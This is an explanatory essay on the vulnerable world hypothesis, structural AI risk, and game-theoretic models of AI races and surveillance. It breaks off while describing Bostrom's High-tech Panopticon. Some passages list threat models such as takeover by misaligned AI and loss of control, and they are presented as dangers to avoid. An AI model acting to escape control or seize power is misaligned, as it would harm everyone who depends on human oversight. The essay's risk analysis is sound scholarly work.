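# Preventive policing and global governance as remedies for AI race risk, and their cost in concentrated power

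## The vulnerable world hypothesis and the structural view of AI risk

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless policing and governance become far stronger. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set it out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe proposed a structural perspective on artificial intelligence in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (February 2019). This perspective examines how incentives and surroundings can make AI dangerous even when nobody means harm and no machine malfunctions. Dafoe, who directed a centre within the same institute as Bostrom, covered both ideas in a talk, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (2019).

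Bostrom's argument leads to two remedies. Each state would need police able to stop the worst acts before anyone completes them, and the world would need an authority able to hold states to an agreement even when a government thinks its security depends on breaking it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give a reason to want similar remedies for AI, since competing developers may give up caution that each would prefer to keep. But they also list monopolistic markets and lost privacy among the harms, which is a reason to worry about the remedies.

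### The urn and the black ball

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Once drawn, a ball cannot be put back. Humanity as a whole has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck, though he notes that European ships and weapons could count as one for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, who had not invented them. He defines "technology" broadly enough that an ideology or a way of organizing people could in principle be a black ball.

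Bostrom's main illustration is an altered history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make. In Bostrom's version, a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass are enough. Szilard cannot persuade his colleagues to keep the discovery secret without revealing it to them. If he convinces the American government to shut down physics departments, the expelled students speculate about the reason, and some guess correctly. Scientists abroad discover the method independently. After the first cities burn, governments confiscate glass and batteries, but plenty stays hidden. In the scenario Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and live without electricity, while the police raid homes and execute anyone who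 holds forbidden materials.

The formal statement is more guarded than the story. If technological development continues, Bostrom writes, civilization will at some point attain capabilities that make its devastation "extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That last phrase is his name for today's world order, which he defines by three features:

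- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** No dependable mechanism solves coordination problems between states, least of all where vital security interests are at stake.
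- **Diverse motives.** Many actors want money, power, status or comfort, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states. Bostrom adds a second anarchy within states, because even well-run states fail to stop every murder. That failure would matter far more if a single murderer could kill everyone in a city.

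"Devastation" means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade. Bostrom notes that, as a share of humanity, this death toll would be more than double that of the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years. He set the threshold below human extinction because he wanted a level of harm that even a person who distrusts surveillance, or who values living in a sovereign state, might accept drastic measures to prevent.

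Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question and claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident it is false. His examples of black balls are counterfactual or speculative, so they show that such a technology is conceivable but don't establish how likely it is. By his own account, the reason to want stronger surveillance and governance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and he puts no number on that probability.

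### Four types of vulnerability

A **Type-1** vulnerability is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilization with it. Bostrom's example is "easy nukes", the glass-and-battery bomb. Attackers could end civilization together even if none could do it alone. If one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance, there are about 8,000 such people worldwide, and a few hundred would be enough. The harder a technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to qualify. A bomb that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build and yields a few kilotons might leave most cities standing. If the same five people could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from one release, civilization would probably fall within a few years.

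In a **Type-2a** vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so. Bostrom's example, "safe first strike", starts from the Cold War, when the two superpowers' arsenals peaked at some 70,000 warheads. By the mid-1960s each side could expect to retaliate after an attack, largely because submarines were so hard to find, and this made striking first unattractive. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whoever struck first would have come through fairly well and the other side would have perished. Two governments that both wanted peace might then have rushed into war out of fear. The harm can also be a risk rather than a certainty. If the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1 per cent chance that their bomb would ignite the atmosphere, they might still have tested it for fear that Germany would get there first.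 Bostrom suggests in a note that a race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could involve the same kind of gamble.

**Type-2b** involves a great many weak actors instead of a few strong ones. Each gains from doing something slightly damaging, and the combined damage is devastating. The example is "worse global warming", a world in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than ours is, so that ordinary driving, farming and power generation cause 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about three.

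**Type-0** covers technologies with a hidden danger that devastates civilization by accident when someone discovers them. Bostrom imagines a physics experiment that sets off a process converting all ordinary matter on Earth into "strange" matter. Physicists have analysed this possibility and found the chance negligible, but such analyses can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a thermonuclear test, Castle Bravo, would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. A case counts as Type-0 only if the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had all coordinated perfectly. If they went ahead only because a rival might, the case belongs under Type-2a.

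Type-1 differs from both forms of Type-2 in whose motives lead to the damage. In Type-1, destructive capacity spreads so widely that it reaches the rare people with apocalyptic aims. Only a tiny share of people want to blow up a city, but that is still thousands of people. In Type-2, the incentives favour harm, so ordinary people and governments cause it for familiar reasons such as money, convenience or fear of an enemy. Driving, for example, contributes to global warming because so many car owners do it, and would not be a problem if only a tiny fraction did.

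### Four routes to stability

Bostrom calls the world "stabilized" against a vulnerability when it has moved far enough from the semi-anarchic default condition to prevent the catastrophe. He considers four ways to stabilize it: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance.

Bostrom finds restricting technological development too weak as a general protection because, on his broad definition of technology, it would mean stopping nearly all inventive activity everywhere. He thinks that is unrealistic, and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does support narrower limits. For instance, he would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, since a cheaper and smaller enrichment plant helps anyone who wants a secret bomb far more than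 it helps the buyers of electricity. More generally, he favours differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This gives people more time to prepare, but it does not help where attack keeps its advantage over defence however far technology advances.

Changing people's motives has a different problem for each type of vulnerability. For Type-1, even a large success would reduce the risk only slightly. Bostrom assumes great uncertainty, spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, about how many destructive people it would take to devastate civilization with some future technology. Halving the number of such people shifts it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the uncertainty spans three to six orders, the risk falls by about 5 to 10 percentage points rather than by half, which fits the 5 or 10 per cent reduction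 that Bostrom considers plausible.

For Type-2b, Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction of their annual income, but causes civilization to collapse if half the world takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent would be enough to persuade half of humanity, judging by how little most people give to global charity. This is thin evidence, and he concedes that people may sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to do good. Still, if a moral awakening doubled the threshold from 1 per cent to 2, the outcome would change only in cases where the private gain lies between those two figures. He is more hopeful about Type-2a, where there are few actors. Two nuclear powers that felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do would have little to fear from a safe first strike, though he does not claim that such feelings are easy to produce.

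That leaves policing and governance. Preventive policing is the main answer to Type-1, and Bostrom illustrates its extreme form with a vignette in which everyone wears a monitored camera around the neck. Policing does little about Type-2a, where governments are the danger. Type-2a calls for global governance, as does Type-2b whenever some states would rather leave restraint to others. Some dangers require both policing and governance. If anyone could make a dangerous pathogen, every state would have to police its citizens, and a single state that refused, perhaps out of respect for privacy, would put all the others at risk. Bostrom thinks that with both in place, the world could survive most vulnerabilities and safely go on inventing.

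Bostrom acknowledges that he says very little about the drawbacks of the two remedies, which he takes to be well known already. He names despotism and a captured world government among them. He "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against the remedies, and claims only to add a new consideration in their favor. Readers who take the paper as a call for a world police force are misreading it, although the mistake is understandable, because the paper describes the benefits at length and the costs in a short paragraph.

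### The structural perspective

Zwetsloot and Dafoe had a more practical complaint about how people who worked on AI policy in 2019 tended to sort its dangers into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant that a person used AI unethically, for example to fake a video of a politician. An accident meant that a system behaved in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and therefore to measures such as ethical guidelines, restricted access, punishment and better engineering. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the chain of causes was often much longer.

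Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant that a country had to mobilize its army quickly and completely or hardly at all. On one prominent account, this helped turn a crisis into a general war among states that mostly thought they were defending themselves. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as the two writers acknowledge, so the case illustrates the idea more than it proves it. They also compare the situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which skier set it off.

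The structural view suggests asking whether a danger would go away if one agent had behaved differently. With misuse it often would, if the malicious person had a change of heart or lost access to the tool. With an accident, a more patient or competent engineer might have been enough to prevent it. A risk is structural to the extent that it would stay at about the same level, because the same incentives and surroundings would lead the next person to make a similar choice.

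Influence runs in two directions. One is that AI can change the environment in which people act. If it helped a state find hidden missiles and submarines, rival governments would have reason to escalate early in a crisis, and the resulting war might not involve AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe put several economic and social harms in the same category: monopolistic markets if AI gives larger firms a growing advantage, displaced workers if machines become cheaper, and less privacy if AI makes personal data easier to gather and sell.

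The environment also changes how people build and use AI. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and early commentary blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

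The Uber case fits the test imperfectly, since one stubborn manager who insisted on the brake could have saved that life. The pressure made such stubbornness less likely, at Uber and presumably elsewhere. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), a forum post by Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk rather than as a third category, so the same crash can be partly an accident and partly the product of bad incentives. On their view, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how far a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures.

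Researchers at Google DeepMind, by then including Dafoe, still treat structural risk as a separate category. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lists it as one of four areas of risk, alongside misuse, mistakes and misalignment (an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent). A harm is structural if it arises from the interaction of several people, organizations or AI systems, and if no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented it. The researchers, who work for one of the companies competing in the AI race, leave these risks out of their plan on the ground that a developer can do little about problems that call for new norms or institutions.

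Recent expert reviews treat competitive pressure as a hazard in itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have weaker reasons to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a firm that spends heavily on precautions may lose ground to a faster rival. Governments face a similar choice if they believe other countries are not taking comparable measures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 international experts, lists "competitive dynamics" as a risk and defines it as a race for advantage that makes unsafe releases more likely. One anonymous respondent expected market forces to push firms into releasing models even when the firms knew internally that outsized harms were probable. These are informed judgements about incentives, but they do not measure how much caution any company has actually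 given up.

### Where the two accounts meet

The structural test sorts Bostrom's types fairly well. Type-2b passes easily, because one driver who sells her car leaves the climate as it was. A Type-2a race with many entrants also passes, because another developer takes the place of any that drops out. A race between two superpowers is less clear, because it could matter a great deal if either government changed its mind. Type-1 is an odd case because each attack would plainly be misuse, yet arresting one plotter barely lowers the risk when thousands of others could do the same. The danger persists because so many people could attack, even though hardly anyone has an incentive to. Type-0 is not structural, since by definition better coordination would not have changed the decision.

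The two accounts propose more similar remedies than their tone suggests. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask for collective norms and institutions, cite the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a precedent, and do not mention the neck-worn cameras that Bostrom discusses. But they say such norms require a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means to monitor those lines, and political means to punish whoever crosses them. Bostrom's remedies also rely on monitoring and punishment, but he wants them in a much stronger form because he has much worse outcomes in mind.

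Preventive policing and global governance could themselves cause some of these structural harms. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's concern about privacy was mostly that companies erode it by trading in data, but a state that can intercept any small group of plotters also has to know a great deal about everyone else. The monopolies they had in mind were commercial, but an institution that can overrule every government is a more serious monopoly. Shah and colleagues make the connection more directly, as their examples of structural risk include both a gradual loss of human control to AI systems and AI surveillance that helps to lock in a dictatorship. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2022) argues that strong global institutions may ultimately be necessary to avoid the worst risks of great-power competition, but also warns that ubiquitous surveillance and autonomous weapons could make totalitarianism more robust.

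A remedy for one structural risk could produce another. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) adds harmful feedback loops to the structural account, in which technology alters incentives and the altered incentives then drive the use of technology. A safety regime could start such a loop if frightened states built an apparatus to watch AI developers and compel them to stop, and ambitious people then wanted to control it. Good intentions in its first director would not remove the danger, because the powers would pass to a successor, as one would expect from the structural test. Bostrom grants something similar in a note, where he says that either of his remedies might in theory raise civilization's total vulnerability.

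## How an AI race rewards taking risks

An AI race is a Type-2a vulnerability if a few powerful developers could devastate civilization and competition gives each of them a reason to risk doing so, even if none of them wants the harm. Bostrom's hypothetical variant of the 1945 bomb test, in which the test has a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, shows how competition can lead people to take such a risk when they would all rather wait.

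In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the worry that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not. In Bostrom's variant, settling the question would take another ten years of study. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted humanity to wait that long, but they could not have counted on Hitler to wait.

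If each side believes the other is reckless, that is enough to create a race, even if the belief is wrong. The Allies, for example, could have been wrong about how reckless Hitler would be in pursuing the atomic bomb. Bostrom cites an account by Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, which suggests that the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed a runaway reaction with Hitler and that this may have reduced Hitler's interest in the bomb.

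In a race to superintelligence, the equivalent choice for a leading developer might be to launch its AI before it is safe or give up its lead to someone willing to take greater risks. A single 1 per cent risk would not make devastation "extremely likely", as the vulnerable world hypothesis requires. Whether the hypothesis applies therefore depends largely on how much risk developers would accept under competition, which Bostrom addresses by citing a model he built with two colleagues.

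### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so once a team has won, the risk depends only on that team's precautions.

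A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below s − d, so its AI would work with a probability just under s − d. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e) to the follower, because the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower values that success at 1 − e. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when s − d = s(1 − e), which simplifies to s = d/e. If the leader were any safer than this, the follower would cut its own precautions and overtake. If d/e is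 more than 1, the leader can be completely safe without being overtaken.

For a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (d/e, at most 1) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |

In the first row, the leader has to cut its precautions until a follower with none could catch up but not overtake it. The follower never builds anything, so all the risk comes from the leader. The leader may sincerely worry about safety and still accept an 80 per cent chance of disaster, because it expects a worse outcome if it is overtaken.

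Under the formula, the two ways to reduce the risk are to increase the lead and to lower enmity. At full enmity, the lead d would have to grow from 0.2 to 1 before the leader took every precaution. Lowering enmity e to 0.2 while keeping the lead at 0.2 would have the same effect. Only the larger lead requires concentration, because it puts one developer far ahead of the rest, while lower enmity leaves the number of developers and their capabilities unchanged.

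Enmity here measures how much worse a team expects to fare if someone else wins. A government could therefore have low enmity towards a state it detests, if it trusted that state to share the benefits and leave it alone. Armstrong and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce enmity: building trust, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims and merging into joint projects. Merging is a mixed case because it lowers enmity by reducing the number of independent developers.

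### More teams and more information

The model can also give the average risk when nobody has fixed the size of the lead in advance. Each team draws its capability at random from a range between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill mostly decides the race, and a low μ means that a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety. With μ close to 0, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions at all. With μ at 1, so that capability varies as widely as safety can, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

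| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in every case shown, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field.

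Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race in their model is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader that learns a rival is close behind. This finding applies only to openness about how advanced each project is. The model includes no agreements, so it cannot show what happens when a team learns that its rival is keeping one. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy about capability could itself hinder trust.

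These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that precautions reduce speed at a fixed rate, and that any team willing to go slowly enough can be perfectly safe. If nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system safe, even a developer with no rivals would face some risk. The model also treats a disaster as no worse than a rival's victory when enmity is at its maximum, although many people would rather come second than go extinct.

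*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes an experimental game in which two companies race for a prize over an average of nine rounds. In each round, a company chooses between a safe step, which advances it by 1, and an unsafe one, which advances it by 1.5 but adds to its chance of losing everything it has earned, including the prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives the expected total for each company, before any deduction for that risk, as 59 if both always play safe and 68 if neither ever does. So if the risk of ruin from constant unsafe play is above roughly 13 per cent, both would be better off playing safe, even though the unsafe step earns more in every round.

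The game's main finding is that falling behind drives players to unsafe choices. This differs slightly from Armstrong's model, in which the threat from a follower is enough to make the leader reckless. But in the game, a reckless company can ruin only itself. A developer that lost control of a superintelligence would ruin its rivals too, and players facing that prospect might behave differently.

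### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who favour racing to build advanced AI often say that if we don't build it, they will. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, points out that this assumes the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would rather both cooperate than both defect. Each country would therefore race even if it were certain that the other was holding back.

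*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches that result with a short formula, in which a state's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Alignment work slows the growth of capability, so every state does as little of it as it can. This conclusion depends on leaving catastrophe out of the formula, which the paper does because it considers defeat by a rival an immediate danger and misalignment a future one. Governments may well think this way, but that does not establish that racing is good for them.

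Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from the same dilemma and revise its payoffs in three steps. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. The numbers below are what one country receives in each outcome:

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
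|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Counting the catastrophic risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubting that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe: a takeover by misaligned systems, misuse by whoever controls aligned ones, a preventive war, accumulating disruptions that end in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Better alignment techniques would directly address only one of these. A race gives researchers less time to study each generation of models before a more powerful one replaces it. If development goes twice as fast, they have half as long.

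The second change makes victory less attractive. Advocates of racing expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. That may take a very large lead, which is hard to keep when rivals can steal a finished model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only the top level would keep out a determined and well-resourced state. Rivals might also use sabotage or missile strikes if they saw domination coming. But AI that rapidly improves itself could produce a large lead before anyone could respond, though its makers would also be more likely to lose control of it.

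The third change makes joint restraint more valuable, because countries that cooperate could work on safety together and might become less likely to fight. This produces a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each country does best by holding back if the other does and by racing if the other races.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy after the second change, but this is true only of strict dominance. On those payoffs, a country that races does equally well if its rival holds back (3 either way) and better if its rival races (1 instead of 0), so a cautious government would still race. The case for restraint depends on the last change, from 3 to 5, which reflects a judgement about how well cooperation would work. A government that doubts that judgement will still act on the payoffs in the third row.

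They ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs, not the numbers. They take no position on what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless. They reply that no country has that certainty, and that one country's restraint makes the other's more likely. They also mention, though their tables leave this out, that extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory. If so, even a country facing a rival determined to race might do better to hold back.

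### When assurance is enough

A trust dilemma and a prisoner's dilemma need different remedies. In a trust dilemma, a country has no reason to race if it knows its rival is holding back, so the main task is to give it that knowledge, and inspectors might be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, the country would race even if it knew this, because its best outcome is to race while its rival holds back. Someone then has to punish countries that race, and would have to be very powerful to punish a superpower.

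On the last row of the table, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will do the same. This low threshold depends on the exact payoffs. If joint restraint were worth 3.1 instead of 5, the order of the outcomes would be unchanged, but the government would need to be about 91 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. Some trust dilemmas therefore call for verification so thorough that it begins to resemble the intrusive surveillance a prisoner's dilemma would require. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that enforcement might have to be very strong and respond to quite small violations.

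Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out when a race to AGI is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a coordination game. Their model, developed at the research organization RAND, has two identical countries, one of which will certainly build AGI first. The first to build it receives A and the other receives B. If either country speeds up at the expense of safety, both suffer an expected loss of c. A country that stays careful while its rival speeds up has a chance x, less than one half, of finishing first. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. If it is less than c, the race is a coordination game, in which it is stable for both countries to stay careful and also stable for both to speed up.

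Suppose that finishing first is worth 10, finishing second is worth 4, and a careful country facing a hasty one has a 30 per cent chance of winning. Speeding up alone then raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent, a gain of 0.2 × 6, or 1.2. If the expected loss from haste is 1, each country speeds up whatever the other does. If it is 2, each prefers to stay careful as long as the other does. In both cases, a country that expects its rival to speed up will do so too, because it faces the expected loss either way and staying careful would only reduce its chance of winning. This is why Abraham and colleagues think that shared fear of catastrophe is not enough unless each side can check what the other is doing.

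They also consider countries that choose repeatedly whether to cooperate until AGI arrives, and that earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, those earnings matter more, and the threat of losing them can sustain cooperation even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI could come at any moment, the prize for finishing first outweighs them. This kind of agreement is therefore easier to make early, when the danger also seems least urgent. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, finds that taking account of cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could also create conditions for cooperation.

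The remaining gap in Armstrong's model is that it never treats disaster as worse than defeat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) fills this gap with a model in which two states choose between pausing and racing. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. A catastrophe is worth −C, where C can be arbitrarily large.

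In the model, C is how bad a government thinks a catastrophe would be relative to how good victory would be. When two equally capable states are fairly sure superintelligence is possible (an uncertainty setting of 0.1), both race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma, where a mutual pause serves both states' interests but neither would stop alone. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. Both thresholds might seem low to someone who takes extinction seriously, but perhaps not to a leader who thinks mainly about the next war or election.

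Roussel and colleagues also find that a lead can be less reassuring than in the earlier model. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to have an 88 per cent chance of winning on equal terms, and C is 2. The leader then pauses whatever its rival does, because its lead allows it to, and the laggard races whatever the leader does, because racing is its only hope. This situation is called Subversion in the model. Even if the dominant developer is careful, someone may still have to stop the one in second place.

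These papers are less independent than they look. Leonard Dung co-wrote both *Against racing to AGI* and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, and two of his co-authors on the second paper work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence. Still, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) had already called the race a trust dilemma, and the RAND model allows for either game. The papers largely agree that the type of game depends on how bad governments think a catastrophe would be and how much they expect to gain by winning, but the models cannot determine what governments believe.

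### The case for racing

Serious advocates of racing accept that advanced AI is dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", and that it could use up part of this lead to get safety right. This corresponds to a larger lead in Armstrong's formula. If enmity is high and likely to stay so, widening the lead may be the only way left to make room for precautions.

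There are other reasons to hurry. If superintelligence gives its owner control over the world, an authoritarian state that built it first might impose its rule permanently. A pause may also do less for safety than it seems, because alignment researchers need powerful systems to study and, increasingly, to help with the research. And AI that cured diseases or sped up economic growth would help more people if it came sooner.

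Advocates also doubt that rivals would keep an agreement. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes one who writes, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button," and who thinks compliance with any treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce. After Alibaba's chief executive announced a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected to a moratorium, warning that stopping alone would give China an enormous advantage. That is an argument against a unilateral pause, but it gives little reason to oppose a mutual one.

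Some scholars even think that speed could make the world more stable. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) contains conflicting views on whether the greatest danger is a rapid race or the ambiguous period before AGI, when nobody knows who is ahead. If that period is more dangerous, there is a case for getting through it quickly.

Aschenbrenner's argument is the hardest to dismiss, because it starts from the same worry as the case for restraint. It works only if the lead is large enough to leave time for safety work, the government chooses to use that time for it, and rivals do not respond by racing harder or attacking. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) credit a national project of this kind with centralized safeguards and less spread of dangerous AI to terrorists. They rate its risk of misuse as low,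 but its risks of war, loss of control and a bad lock-in as high. For a coordinated global halt, they rate the risks of misuse, war and loss of control as low and the risk of lock-in as medium. These ratings are the judgements of two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, and they assume that a halt can be made to work.

### Three risks of a race

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give the most recent reply to the case for racing. They argue that a country which starts a race could lose it, provoke a war, or help create an AI that nobody controls.

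A country that joins the race may lose it, since at most one country can come first. Americans who support racing because they fear a Chinese victory should therefore ask whether racing makes that victory more likely. China may not currently be trying to win. Rendall and colleagues see little of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and they find no clear public sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has also allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd in an all-out race.

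This evidence is suggestive at best, since a government that wanted to race secretly would hide the signs. Companies also compete regardless of what governments intend, and Abraham and colleagues assume that technology firms around the world are already racing to AGI. But if Beijing has not yet decided whether to race, an American sprint could lead it to do so.

War could break out because AI capabilities are harder to measure than missile stockpiles, so two governments might each believe they were stronger. A state might also fear that its rival's AI would soon be able to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles, and strike while it still could. Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over computing that seems harmless. An attack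 would be easier to imagine if the rival's AI were obviously improving itself at a rapid pace.

Losing control of AI has no close parallel in earlier arms races. A race leaves less time for alignment research, draws people away from it and makes cooperation on it harder. With several developers, the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. Officials might knowingly accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative were defeat, which is the same choice as in Bostrom's bomb test but with at least ten times the risk. Some people during the Cold War reasoned similarly when they said they would be better dead than Red.

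Aschenbrenner's plan, in their view, assumes that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and would then accept American terms or be disarmed with tolerable losses. It also assumes that Washington would use its lead for safety, though they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make a foreign tyranny permanent, but an American monopoly on it could also make a dictatorship in the United States permanent.

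Rendall and colleagues think some steps can be taken without waiting for a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No country gains when a rival loses control of its AI, so whoever finds a good alignment method has a selfish reason to share it. In Armstrong's model, sharing would reduce how much precautions slow development, without changing the lead or the enmity, and it would not require anyone to have the power to compel others. It works only if such methods exist and slow development so little that a frightened competitor will use them.

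## What mass surveillance can and cannot prevent

Sharing alignment methods helps developers who want to be careful, while preventive policing is meant for people who would go ahead even if they knew the police would catch them afterwards. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use an easy means of mass destruction whatever the penalty. Since punishment cannot deter such people, the police would have to notice their preparations and stop them before they finished.

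Whether the police could stop an attack depends on how long it takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from legal activity. The glass-and-battery bomb would be hard to stop on all three counts, because someone could assemble it quickly at home and appear to be repairing a lamp. Five people who spent a year making a pathogen would give the police far more time, though much of their work might resemble ordinary laboratory research. Bostrom still thinks a state making full use of 2019 technology could plausibly have dealt with a considerable part of the Type-1 range. He doesn't test this claim, but he describes what an intensive surveillance system might look like.

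### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom calls his imagined system the High-tech Panopticon, a name that recalls Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could see into every cell. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" (Bostrom notes that the Orwellian name is deliberate) around the neck. Its cameras and microphones point in several directions, and it continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI software works out what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues.

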